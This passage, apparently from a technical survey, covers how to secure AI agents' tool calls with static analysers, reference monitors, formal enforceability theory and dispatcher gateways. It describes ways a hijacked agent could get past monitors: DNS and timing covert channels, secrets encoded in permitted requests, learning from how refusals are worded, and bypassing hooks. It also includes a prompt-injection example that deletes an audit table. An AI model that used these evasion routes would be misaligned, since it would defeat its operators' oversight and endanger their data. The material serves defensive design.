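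The rules cover 143 constructs in five frameworks: the OpenAI SDK, LangChain with LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. The graph's nodes represent agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), stored memory, and control policies such as a required approval. Component edges connect an agent to its parts. Control edges show where execution may go next, and data edges show where information may flow, for example from an agent into a tool's arguments and from the tool's result back to the agent.

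Control edges come from a set of triples. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{C}$ the capabilities and $\mathcal{G}$ the control policies, then

$$T \subseteq \mathcal{A} \times (\mathcal{G} \cup \{\bot\}) \times (\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{C}).$$

A triple $(a, \bot, t)$ means that agent $a$ may pass control directly to $t$, a tool or another agent, and it produces the edge $a \to t$. A triple $(a, g, t)$ means that policy $g$ guards the transfer, so the path becomes $a \to g \to t$. If the builder's shell needed approval, the graph would have an approval node between the builder and `run_shell`.

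Every tool on an agent's list gets a control edge, even if the model would never choose it. This over-approximation is appropriate because nobody can predict which tool the model will choose.

An auditor can then search the graph. The search that Wang and colleagues evaluated looks for prompts that could influence a call to a sensitive tool:

$$\text{P2T} = \{(p,a,c) : p \leadsto_{\text{data}} a,\;\; a \leadsto_{\text{ctrl}} c,\;\; (a,c) \in E_{\text{arg}}\}.$$

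This means that information from prompt $p$ can reach agent $a$, the agent's control edges lead to the sensitive tool $c$, and what the agent has read can enter the tool's arguments. In the example, a prompt to the triager can influence the builder through the handoff, and the builder writes the shell's command. An auditor who looked only at the triager's tool list would see no tool riskier than `read_issue`.

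### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that use the five frameworks. AgentFlow found at least one path from a prompt to a privileged tool in 238 of them, or 4.4 percent. Of these, 129 could send data to an outside service, 74 could access files, 42 could query a database and 41 could run commands or code. Some could do more than one of these. The median analysis took 14 seconds.

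Two of the researchers checked 100 of AgentFlow's reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but they judged the tool at its end to be harmless. Thirteen of these tools could access local files without writing or deleting them, seven could only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. Whether the first two groups are false alarms depends on the operator's policy. An operator who wants to protect `ci/deploy.yml` from changes can ignore a tool that only reads files, but one worried about leaked credentials can't, and would count more than 73 of the 100 reports as correct.

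The researchers also checked 100 agents that had privileged tools but no AgentFlow report, and found 9 missed risks. If the sample was random, the true rate among such agents is plausibly between about 4 and 16 percent. The total number missed depends on how many such agents the collection contains. If it contained 3,000, AgentFlow would have missed roughly 270 risky agents.

The misses came from custom wrappers around commands, wrappers that combine several tools, some LangGraph-specific ways of attaching tools, and dynamic tool binding or custom orchestration. Dynamic binding means that the program attaches a tool to an agent at runtime, so the source contains no fixed list of tools. Custom orchestration means that developers write their own agent loop, which the rules for the five frameworks don't recognise. Hou and colleagues, whose analyser searches for agent loops without an effective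 limit, found an example of custom orchestration in the open-source project Bisheng. A wrapper around a language model there has its own loop, which answers the model's web-search calls before the rest of the program receives the reply. An operator who put a permission check in the agent's main dispatcher could easily overlook this second loop.

AgentFlow excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents built in low-code services. This is a serious restriction for coding agents because their users add servers and skills after installation, so even the product's complete source code would not list the tools in a given session. AgentFlow also treats each tool as a single node, without analysing the code inside it. It can establish that the builder may call `run_shell`, but not what happens to `ci/deploy.yml` afterwards.

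AgentFlow is still a clear improvement for audits. On 60 of the projects, it recovered a median of 28 edges per project. Agentic Radar, which mostly reads the code's syntax, recovered a median of 2 and failed on 29 of the projects. Agent-Wiz, a similar tool, recovered none. An auditor needs those edges to see that a harmless-looking agent has a route to a shell, though more edges don't guarantee a more accurate graph.

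### Putting a check at every site

Some systems use an analyser's results for enforcement. Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider developed the idea of an inlined reference monitor, in which a rewriting program inserts the permission checks into the code it is meant to control. For a file write, the result might look like this:

```python
check("write", path)            # inserted by the rewriter
open(path, "w").write(content)
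```

The check runs immediately before the effect, when the program has the actual path, so it can decide on `ci/deploy.yml` even if the analyser couldn't determine the path beforehand. However, the rewriter can insert checks only at the sites it finds. If it misses one, the program performs that action unchecked, and the system is no longer complete in the sense defined earlier.

The same error rate matters more in enforcement than in an audit. An audit that finds most of the risky paths is still useful, but a monitor that covers most of the write sites leaves the rest open. An agent that fails on one route may then try another, as OpenCode did in Dhuri's experiment.

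Engineers can make the monitor depend less on the call graph by putting the check inside the function that performs the effect. A call through reflection or the dispatcher's table then runs the same check as a direct call. The engineers must still find every function that can cause an effect, a problem that also arises with the hooks inside an operating system's kernel. They must also stop code from bypassing those functions by, for instance, starting another program or loading compiled code that makes its own system calls.

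Another option is to rewrite each piece of code when the program loads it, which also covers code that arrives during the run. Java supports this, and *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) gives an example that intercepts any attempt to shut down the Java runtime. Rewriting code at load time would not help with a tool on somebody else's server, because that code never loads on the operator's machine.

### Java's Security Manager

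Java's designers put the checks inside the library functions, and their Security Manager shows the long-term drawbacks of that approach. In two proposals, OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, explained why it abandoned the Security Manager.

The Security Manager dates from Java 1.0, when browsers downloaded small programs called applets and ran them on the user's machine. It let local code do everything but let applets from elsewhere do almost nothing. According to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), Java's library then had only eight main packages, so its developers could make each sensitive function call the Security Manager before doing anything. For example, the code that opens a file for writing passed the file's name to a method called `checkWrite`, which could block the operation.

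Java 1.1 added features such as database connections, remote calls and reflection, and the designers no longer wanted all trusted code to have access to all of them. In Java 1.2, they changed the rule so that all code started without permissions and users granted it specific ones. As the library grew, more methods had to check permissions. By the time of the second proposal, Mullan and Buckley counted more than 1,000 of them.

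More than 1,200 methods in Java's library also had to raise their own privileges, because the Security Manager approved an operation only if all the code that led to it had permission. For example, an application that asks for the local time may not have permission to read files, but Java has to read its own time-zone database to answer. The time function therefore had to assert its own, stronger permission. The library's maintainers had to review every change to these methods and design every new function with the permission rules in mind.

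Mullan gives three reasons why few developers used the Security Manager. First, permissions were all or nothing. A developer who only wanted to restrict reading to one directory still had to list every other permission the application needed, because there was no way to allow everything except certain reads. Second, an application needed its own permissions and those of every library it called. Many developers avoided the work by granting every permission to everything. Third, the checks were often too slow, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. Mullan adds that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 weaknesses on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous kinds of software weakness.

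OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a future release will remove the remaining API. Mullan and Buckley recommend isolating untrusted code with mechanisms outside Java, such as containers and operating system restrictions.

Neither proposal lists missing checks as a reason for the removal. Java's maintainers removed the feature because it had hardly any users and was what they call an "ongoing and expensive burden". The case is therefore weak evidence that such checks fail to stop attacks, and better evidence that they are hard to maintain. An agent host that puts a permission check in each tool function has far fewer functions to maintain than Java did, but it must also add the right check to every new one. If the permissions are too tedious to set, its users may allow everything,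 as Java's users did.

### Summarising a tool's effects and confining the rest

Static analysis works better when something else handles the cases it can't decide. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Brown University that analyses a tool's code to find out what kinds of effects it may have, and uses small sandboxes to check the details when the tool runs.

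The analyser takes the source code of a tool server written in Rust and follows the flow of data from each tool's inputs to library functions that have outside effects. It produces a summary called a synopsis. The researchers took a `write_file` tool from an existing server and secretly added a line that reports usage statistics over the network. The tool's description mentioned only the file. The synopsis revealed the addition in its third line:

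```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The synopsis is enough to enforce a broad rule such as "no network access", but not "write only under `src/`", because the model supplies the path later, as an argument. An operator with only the synopsis would have to reject the tool altogether to guarantee the second rule.

To avoid this, the tool's developer replaces the ordinary write with a sandboxed version that takes the permitted paths as an extra argument. Since the developer may forget a write or pass the wrong settings, the analyser makes a second pass to check that effects go through a sandbox and that no code can alter the settings before they reach it. Any effect outside a sandbox appears in the synopsis as unprotected, and the agent's host refuses the call unless the policy explicitly allows that effect. A forgotten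 write therefore leads to a refusal, provided that the analyser finds it.

The server sends the synopsis when it connects. For each call, the host compares the synopsis with the current policy and, if the call may proceed, sends the settings along with the arguments. If the housekeeping server worked this way, the host could allow `tidy_repo` to write under `src/`, and an attempt to write to `ci/deploy.yml` would fail inside the sandbox, even though the call has no arguments to inspect.

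Adam and colleagues tested three situations, each in a version the user wanted and a version with an unwanted effect. In the first, the agent saved a key to a local file and edited the user's shell settings, and the unwanted version put the file in the wrong directory. The second involved proprietary code and the hidden statistics. In the third, the agent published a project on GitHub, and the unwanted version included a secret key. They recorded the sessions once and replayed them to test every protection method on the same tool calls.

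| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server, with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the six test cases, static analysis alone blocked every unwanted version but also refused one legitimate file write because it couldn't rule out a forbidden path. The sandboxes removed that false alarm. These results are only a demonstration because the designers chose the cases themselves. The researchers also made the prototype's task easier by assuming a correct policy for every call. In the GitHub case, for example, something had to recognise that the file contained a secret before the policy could forbid sending it.

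The approach also depends on the analyser missing no effects. Rust's strict type system helps the prototype's analyser classify effects reliably. Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript, and the researchers expect sound analysis of these languages to be much harder and to cause more false refusals. If an analyser for Python dropped unresolved calls as OPAL does, any effect it missed would be missing from the synopsis and would not be sandboxed.

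Remote servers pose another problem, because the host cannot verify that the synopsis belongs to the code the server is running. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware proves what software a machine has loaded. Their prototype consists of the analyser, the sandbox library and a modified host, and does not yet include attestation.

The analyser can't read the commands that a tool passes to a shell either. The prototype runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, checks the changes afterwards, and sends the command's network traffic through a proxy that permits only certain domains. This covers every program the command starts, so `python fix.py` could not change `ci/deploy.yml` unnoticed. The proxy filters requests only by domain, so a policy that lets a tool fetch files from the repository's host would also let it push a change there.

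## What a runtime monitor can guarantee, and on which assumptions

A runtime monitor checks each effect when a tool attempts it, compares it with the rules and with what has happened so far, and allows or denies it. The monitor therefore doesn't have to predict what the tool will do. Even if a tool's safety depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, a monitor on file writes only has to check the path of each write the tool attempts. It can do the same for a tool that arrived a minute ago from an unknown server, as long as the tool's writes reach the monitor.

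However, the monitor knows only the past and the proposed next step, so there are rules it cannot enforce.

### Rules a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Call each attempted effect an event, and the sequence of events in a run a trace. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a step that would break the rule. One of his examples prohibits sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to remember a single fact:

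```python
has_read = False

def monitor(event):
    global has_read
    if event.kind == "send" and has_read:
        return "halt"
    if event.kind == "file_read":
        has_read = True
    return "allow"
```

This rule is a safety property, which means that every violation is complete after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. Formally, write $\hat P(\sigma)$ if the trace $\sigma$ obeys the rule, and $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ if $\sigma'$ is a prefix of $\sigma$, meaning an initial part of it. Then $\hat P$ is a safety property if, for every trace $\sigma$,

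$$\neg\hat P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\,\sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall\,\tau \succeq \sigma' :\; \neg\hat P(\tau),$$

where $\sigma'$ is finite. This $\sigma'$ is a finite bad prefix. In the example, a file read followed by a send is a bad prefix, whatever the program does next.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. His argument uses three facts about the monitor.

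1. It watches one run, so the rule must judge each run on its own.
2. It cannot see the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put things right. The program might stop before that step.
3. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

A runtime monitor cannot exactly enforce rules about information flow because it observes only one run, and whether a secret influenced an outgoing message depends on what the message would have been with a different secret. The test that Li and colleagues use for the mail skill compares pairs of runs in this way, so no monitor can enforce exactly that condition. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no sending after reading, but that also blocks harmless messages.

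Schneider's theorem also implies that a monitor cannot enforce a promise to act. Once a customer has paid, the monitor can block every action by the seller except serving that customer, but it cannot make the seller serve them, because the seller can stop acting.

The converse of the theorem is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. For example, a rule might say that nobody may wait more than sixty seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt the program, but it can't stop time from passing, so it can't prevent a violation. It can enforce the rule if the limit is counted in program steps instead of seconds. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for AI systems: a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

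Agent hosts usually return an error after a denial and let the agent continue. Schneider found that monitors that may notify the program of a violation instead of halting it enforce the same set of rules as monitors that can only halt it.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) set two requirements for enforcement in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves runs that already obey the rule. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce nearly any rule by blocking every action. They proved that a monitor that can only accept actions or halt the program meets both requirements for exactly those safety properties that permit doing nothing and for which a computer can decide whether any finite run complies.

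A monitor that can also suppress actions and insert them later, which Ligatti and colleagues model as an edit automaton, can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For example, a rule might require a program that does anything to eventually write an audit record. Two file writes with no audit record break this rule, but writing the record afterwards repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding the two writes while the program continues as if they had happened. The automaton releases all three actions when the program writes the audit record, and releases nothing if the program never writes it.

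The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, again provided that doing nothing is permitted and it is decidable whether a finite run obeys the rule. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it if and only if infinitely many of the run's prefixes do. The monitor then keeps reaching points at which the actions it has held form a valid run, and can release them. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are rules about complete database transactions. The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property, because a program can keep opening the next resource before it closes the last. It then closes each resource eventually, but never has all of them closed at the same moment.

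The method also requires that the monitor can simulate an action's result without carrying out the action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and acts on the reply. The monitor can't supply the reply without sending the email, and it can't undo the email after sending it.

Many tool calls, like sending an email, cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate which must decide before an irreversible call can enforce exactly those safety policies whose permitted histories it can recognise with its memory and tests. Edit automata can enforce a larger class of policies. The paper's example is the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. If a gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks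 the payment, it disrupts runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

Li and colleagues classify PACE as an edit automaton because it can rewrite and suppress a call's arguments as well as stop the call, and they note that edit automata are strictly more expressive than monitors that can only stop. But Ray shows that for a gate of this kind, replacing one action with another doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies, though it may let more useful work through. The extra power comes from holding an action and releasing it later, as the monitor in *Kairos* (2026) does where the environment has a staging area for held effects.

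Operators may not lose much by accepting this restriction. All 15 agent policies in the evaluation of *Agentproof* (2026), a tool that checks agent workflows, were safety properties. That sample is small, and the tool's monitors are designed for such policies. Still, common rules such as "never change this file" and "make at most 10,000 requests" are clearly safety properties.

### A contract for testing a website

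David and colleagues develop a precise form for such rules, called an alignment contract. Their example is the security firm whose agent tests a client's website. The client's letter permits the agent to fetch pages (GET requests) or only their headers (HEAD requests) from subdomains of `example.com`. It prohibits local file operations and new processes, limits the agent to 10,000 requests in total, and allows reports only to the operator's dashboard.

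In the model, an event is a tuple $e = \langle \sigma, p, t, i \rangle$. Here $\sigma$ is the class of effect (network, file or process execution), $p$ its parameters, $t$ the time and $i$ the agent's identifier. For a network event, the parameters are the destination, port, transport protocol, HTTP method and size. A contract $C$ has eight parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the web-testing contract |
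|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Targets in scope | The addresses and ports behind `*.example.com` |
| $E_{\text{allow}}$ | Permitted effects | GET and HEAD over TCP |
| $E_{\text{forbid}}$ | Forbidden effects, which override permitted ones | All file operations and process starts |
| $\text{Res}$, $B$ | Resources to count, and the limit for each | Requests, 10,000 |
| $\text{cost}$ | How much of a resource an event uses | 1 per request |
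| $D$ | Which class of data may go to which destination | Vulnerability reports to the dashboard |
| $\text{flows}$ | The disclosures an event involves | Whatever the software that builds the event declares |

An event $e$ is admissible after a trace $\tau$ if it passes five checks:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Adm}(e,\tau,C) \iff\;& S(\text{target}(e)) \;\wedge\; (\sigma,p)\in E_{\text{allow}} \;\wedge\; (\sigma,p)\notin E_{\text{forbid}}\\
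&\wedge\; \forall r\in\text{Res}:\; \text{cost}_r(e)+\sum_{e'\in\tau}\text{cost}_r(e')\le B(r)\\
&\wedge\; \forall (c,s)\in\text{flows}(e):\; D(c,s).
\end{aligned}
$$

A trace satisfies the contract, written $\tau \models C$, if each event was admissible given the events before it. Later events cannot make an inadmissible event admissible, so every violation has a finite bad prefix.

Suppose the agent begins with a GET request to `api.example.com`. The host is in scope, the contract permits the method, and the count rises from 0 to 1, so the monitor allows the request. It also allows a HEAD request to `login.example.com` and then a GET request for `/admin` on `api.example.com`. The server answers this third request with a redirect to `admin.example-corp.com`, a different domain. The third request was still admissible because its own target was in scope.

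If the agent follows the redirect, it proposes a fourth event. This GET request would pass the method check and bring the count only to $3 + 1 = 4$, but the monitor denies it because the new host is outside $S$. The monitor doesn't add denied events to the trace or count them, so the count stays at 3. It also denies a POST request to `api.example.com`, because the contract doesn't permit that method.

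After another 9,996 allowed requests, the count is 9,999. The next request brings it to 10,000, which is within the budget. The one after that would bring it to 10,001, so the monitor denies it, even if it is otherwise identical to the previous request. With a running total, the budget check takes no longer at the end of the engagement than at the start.

A subdomain of `example.com` may point to another company's servers or to a private address inside a network. The software that prepares the contract for the monitor must therefore resolve each name by a fixed policy, reject private addresses unless the operator has listed them, and renew the results at set intervals. The events contain no page path, so the monitor cannot distinguish `/admin` from any other page on the same host. A client who wanted to block access to `/admin` would need events that include the path.

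### The soundness theorem and its proof

Let $P$ be any finite sequence of events that an agent proposes, and let $\text{Run}_C(P)$ be the events that the monitor allows, starting from an empty trace. David and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 6.5, that for every $P$

$$\text{Run}_C(P) \models C.$$

The proof is by induction on the length of $P$.

1. If $P$ is empty, so is the resulting trace. It satisfies the contract because it contains no inadmissible event.
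2. Otherwise, $P$ consists of a shorter sequence $P_0$ and a final event $e$. Assume that $\tau_0 = \text{Run}_C(P_0)$ satisfies the contract. If the monitor denies $e$, the trace is still $\tau_0$. If it allows $e$, then $\text{Adm}(e,\tau_0,C)$ holds, so every event in the extended trace is admissible given the ones before it.

Because $P$ can be any sequence, the theorem requires no assumption about the model. An attacker may have written every proposal.

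The proof is short because the monitor applies the same test that defines satisfaction. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a similar theorem for a gate in agent frameworks. It answers the objection that such a theorem merely restates the implementation by noting that the proof work exposed two bugs, a clash between runs that reused the same key and an ordering error in a compaction step. This is a good reason to verify the gate's code. But the theorem assumes that every effect waits for the gate's release, and the paper concedes that it meets this condition through engineering, not proof.

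### The Effect Observability Assumption

David and colleagues call the corresponding condition the Effect Observability Assumption. Every effect of a kind covered by the contract must correspond to an event, and the monitor must handle every such event before it takes effect. These two obligations, event-mapping completeness and mediation coverage, apply to any complete permission system. A third obligation is that the `flows` function must list every disclosure the operator has chosen to model. If it labels a vulnerability report as an ordinary request, even a monitor that works correctly will apply the wrong rule.

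The redirect shows how a correct monitor can still fail. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically. Suppose the operator puts the monitor inside a `fetch(url)` tool, which submits one event and then calls such a library. The agent fetches `/admin`, and the monitor approves one request to `api.example.com`. The library sends that request, then follows the redirect and sends another to `admin.example-corp.com`. The real trace violates the contract, but the monitor's trace satisfies it because the second request is missing. The operator can fix this by turning off automatic redirects or by moving the monitor to a proxy that handles each request separately.

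David and colleagues state the general case. Suppose some effect $e^\star$ bypasses the monitor, so it belongs to the real trace but not to $\text{Run}_C(P)$. The theorem is still true of $\text{Run}_C(P)$ but establishes nothing about the real trace. A monitor that covers 99 percent of the channels still cannot limit the number of forbidden requests, because an agent can send any number through the rest. Missing effects can also cause wrong decisions about the events the monitor does receive. If an agent sends 500 requests by another route, the monitor's count is 500 too low, and the monitor will approve requests that exceed the budget.

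A channel can also be missing from the event model. The web-testing contract covers complete HTTP requests and treats the DNS lookup, which translates a host name into an address, as preparation for a request. A hijacked agent could request a page on a host whose name contains a stolen token, such as `token123.evil.com`. If the software looks up the name to build the event, the query can reach the attacker's name server for `evil.com` before the monitor decides. The attacker then has the token even if the monitor denies the request. David and colleagues' framework can treat DNS lookups as events, but someone has to define those events and write rules for them.

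Schneider pointed out the same difficulty with his rule about sending after reading. The rule works only if the definition of `send` includes every way to send a message, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". *Stop Means Stop* includes a static checker that looks for calls that bypass its gate, but it misses dynamic dispatch and anything inside third-party code, the same gaps that affect analysers of agent programs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concludes that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and that isolation must block any other way.

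The theorem also assumes that the monitor handles events one after another. If two requests arrive when the count is 9,999, and the monitor checks both before it updates the count, it allows both and the total reaches 10,001. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language with its own monitor, likewise restricts its proofs to one call at a time. Its monitor deducts a call from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't refund it if the tool fails. With a limit of one email, the agent therefore can't retry after an error, even if it is unclear whether the first email was sent.

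### What a monitor cannot observe

Even if every event reaches the monitor, it cannot act on differences that the events don't record. Write $\text{obs}(\tau)$ for what the monitor observes of a trace. David and colleagues call a set of permitted traces $\mathcal B$ observable if

$$\text{obs}(\tau_1)=\text{obs}(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; (\tau_1\in\mathcal B \iff \tau_2\in\mathcal B).$$

If two runs look the same to the monitor and only one breaks a rule, the monitor cannot enforce that rule exactly.

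Hidden content in permitted messages is one such case. An attacker may control the client's site, and a hijacked agent could put a secret in the path of a GET request to a compromised subdomain. The monitor would receive an event with a permitted host and method, and a size. It could also inspect the content, but the agent could encode the secret. Many useful rules about content also require judging meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data.

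A monitor that leaves such judgments to a classifier has a statistical guarantee at best. Ray shows that, for a given body of information, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, which no combination of classifiers using the same information can lower. Error rates measured without the monitor may also no longer hold once it is running, because an agent may propose different actions after a refusal.

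The agent can also send information through timing. David and colleagues' events include the time, but their contract has no rule about it. An agent could wait one second before a request to signal a 0 and two seconds to signal a 1. The 10,000 permitted requests have 9,999 gaps between them, which is enough to send about 1,250 bytes. An access token is usually much shorter. To prevent this, the operator could make the intervals uniform or add rules about timing patterns.

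A runtime monitor also cannot observe intent. An honest agent looking for a flaw and a hijacked agent looking for the same flaw for an attacker may send identical requests, and the monitor must treat them alike.

No monitor of this kind can guarantee that the agent will eventually find a vulnerability. An agent that has failed so far might still succeed at the next step, so no finite trace can show that the guarantee has been broken. Since an empty trace satisfies every contract, a monitor that denies every call also satisfies the soundness theorem. Operators therefore have to test separately whether the monitor still allows useful work.

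A change that appears to give an agent more freedom can block its work. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that must delete A and then B. It has two single-use permissions, the first to delete B and the second to delete A, and the monitor uses the first one that fits. If the operator extends the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up and leaves no permission to delete B. The agent can then delete A twice but can't finish its task. The researchers built a check for such changes and wrote 51 policy revisions to test it. It certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that did not.

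### What the Lean proofs establish

David and colleagues checked the soundness theorem in Lean, whose small core program, the kernel, verifies that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. An error in the induction is therefore very unlikely. The proof does not establish that a proxy intercepts every request, that the software builds the right event from each request, or that the contract expresses what the client wanted. David and colleagues leave whoever deploys the system to ensure these conditions, and they present a formal model but do not build a monitor.

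A machine-checked theorem can also have little content. In another of David and colleagues' theorems, a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is observable and has finite bad prefixes. The theorem assumes each direction separately, so Lean confirmed only that the two combine into an "if and only if". They describe the result as a schema, whose assumptions someone must still prove for a particular monitor.

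Lean gives only a warning when an author leaves out a proof, as *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting agents' stored memory, explains. Readers have to look at the list of axioms behind a theorem to find out whether it depends on such a gap. Lean also does not check that the formal model matches the system a paper describes in prose, so readers have to judge that themselves. *PerMIT* gives a written argument for the match.

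Agenra narrows the gap between the proof and the running program because the compiled Lean code itself checks each call. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust the Lean compiler, the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the checker, and the declarations of what each tool does. The separation between the agent and the monitor also depends on object identity inside a single Python process, and they acknowledge that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code in that process might therefore bypass the monitor, even though the checking functions have proofs.

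## Checking each call at the dispatcher or gateway

The dispatcher is the earliest place where a runtime monitor has a definite call to check. The call is also close to how people state rules, such as "no edits to `ci/deploy.yml`" or "no emails to customers". Systems published in 2026 put the check either in a hook inside the agent's framework or in a gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tool servers.

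### From the model's reply to the tool's result

With a check, the one-line dispatcher from the running example grows to something like this:

```python
def dispatch(raw_call, session):
    call = parse(raw_call)
    tool = registry.resolve(call.server, call.name)  # unknown tool: deny
    args = normalise(call.arguments, tool.schema)
    request = freeze(tool.id, args)                  # no changes after this

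    verdict = policy.decide(request, session)        # allow, deny or ask
    if verdict == "ask":
        verdict = ask_person(request)
    log.append(request, verdict)
    if verdict != "allow":
        return "Denied."

    result = tool.run(request.args)
    log.append(request, result)
    return result
```

The dispatcher should parse the model's text only once. If the check and the tool use separate parsers, they may extract different arguments, and the check may approve a different call from the one the tool carries out.

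The dispatcher next identifies which tool the call refers to. Tool names are unique only within one MCP server, so it has to look up the server and the name together. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) presents a monitor that rejects any tool missing from its registry. The monitor also takes the tool's destination from the registry and ignores any destination or policy label that the model writes into the arguments, so a hijacked model can't pass off an outside service as an internal one.

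Normalising puts the arguments into a standard form before any rule reads them. Without this step, a rule that permits every path beginning with `src/` would also permit `src/../ci/deploy.yml`, the forbidden file. Arguments can also contain nested lists and objects. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that collects every string in the arguments down to a depth of 32 levels, up to 10,000 strings. If it has to stop early, it flags the call as suspicious. In the paper's tests, the firewall found attack text at depths of 9 and 20, and raised the flag for text at a depth of 50.

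AEGIS then searches the strings for 22 patterns that suggest an attack, such as SQL injection, attempts to leave a permitted directory, and the names of files that usually hold secrets. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, but planted text leads the model to call a database tool with a query that lists all users and then deletes the audit table. A harmless query would use the same tool, so only the argument shows the danger, and AEGIS gives the argument's content priority over the tool's name. After the search, AEGIS compares the call with the operator's own policies, written as JSON Schemas (formal descriptions of acceptable structures and values).

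AEGIS allows calls of low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy, and holds high-risk calls for human review. While AEGIS holds a call, the agent runs no other tool and sends nothing further to the model. The hook polls the gateway every two seconds for the reviewer's decision, for up to five minutes. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a request that nobody answers must be denied.

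A denial can leak information. In an example from *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), a hijacked agent tries to read a protected password file and the monitor refuses. The agent infers from the wording of the refusal that the file exists, and emails this to an outsider. The email contains no data from any tool, so a monitor that only tracks data lets it through. Chinaei's monitor, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), links each denial to the next call and blocks that call too. Chinaei concedes that this will stop some harmless calls and miss leaks that come several calls later. As the algorithm is written, the second refusal also counts as a denial, so one refusal could block every later call in the session. A simpler measure is to word all refusals identically. The agent still learns that the monitor refused the call, but not why, which also makes it harder for an agent that hasn't been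 hijacked to find a permitted alternative.

The dispatcher should log the decision before it runs the tool, because a crash in between could otherwise leave an effect without a record. In AEGIS and ARM, each log entry includes a hash of the previous one (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The chain can't reveal a call that never reached the monitor. Dong and colleagues' monitor records four versions of each call: the one the model generated, the one the monitor let through, the one that ran and the one the destination received. If either of the last two differs from the one the monitor let through, something changed the call after approval.

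These steps add little to the time a model takes to respond, which is typically between one and thirty seconds. Over 1,000 calls, Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 milliseconds. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). All six were database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common attack.

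The perfect score on attacks is weak evidence because the suite contains only known techniques, mostly of the kinds the patterns match. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall may miss new variants. The false alarm rate may not hold for coding agents, because the harmless calls listed in the paper are database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing, with no mention of shell commands. One group of patterns matches the special characters that join shell commands. Such a rule might catch `cd ci && sed -i … dep*.yml`, but it would then also catch the harmless `cd src && make test`.

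### A hook inside the framework or a proxy outside it

AEGIS gets its calls from a hook. A developer adds two lines to the agent's program, and at startup these lines replace functions in the libraries that handle the model's replies. Any reply containing a tool call then goes to the gateway first, and the program waits for the decision. The hook works with 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. It receives calls to local functions such as `write_file`, which never leave the agent's process. It would also cover a second agent loop like the one in Bisheng if that loop uses one of the supported libraries.

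The hook doesn't affect anything that bypasses those libraries. Yuan and colleagues explicitly exclude tool calls and other requests that a program makes outside the libraries. The script `fix.py` from the running example bypasses them because it writes the file without any reply from the model.

A hook also shares a process with the agent's other code, and any code in that process might be able to remove it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include code that runs inside Claude Code. It also warns that administrators who use a central setting to disable all hooks will disable their organisation's own hooks too. By Anderson's reasoning, the trusted system then includes every plugin in the process and everyone who can change its settings.

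If a framework offers several places to check calls, they may not all receive the same calls. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a sequence of steps in which a permission mode or an allow rule can approve a call. Calls that those steps leave open go to `canUseTool`, a function the developer can supply to decide on them. A company that puts its only check in that function misses every call approved earlier. A hook that runs before each tool is a better place for the check. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests an approval system for coding agents by attaching it to such a hook and switching off Claude Code's ordinary permission checks, so that the hook is the only check.

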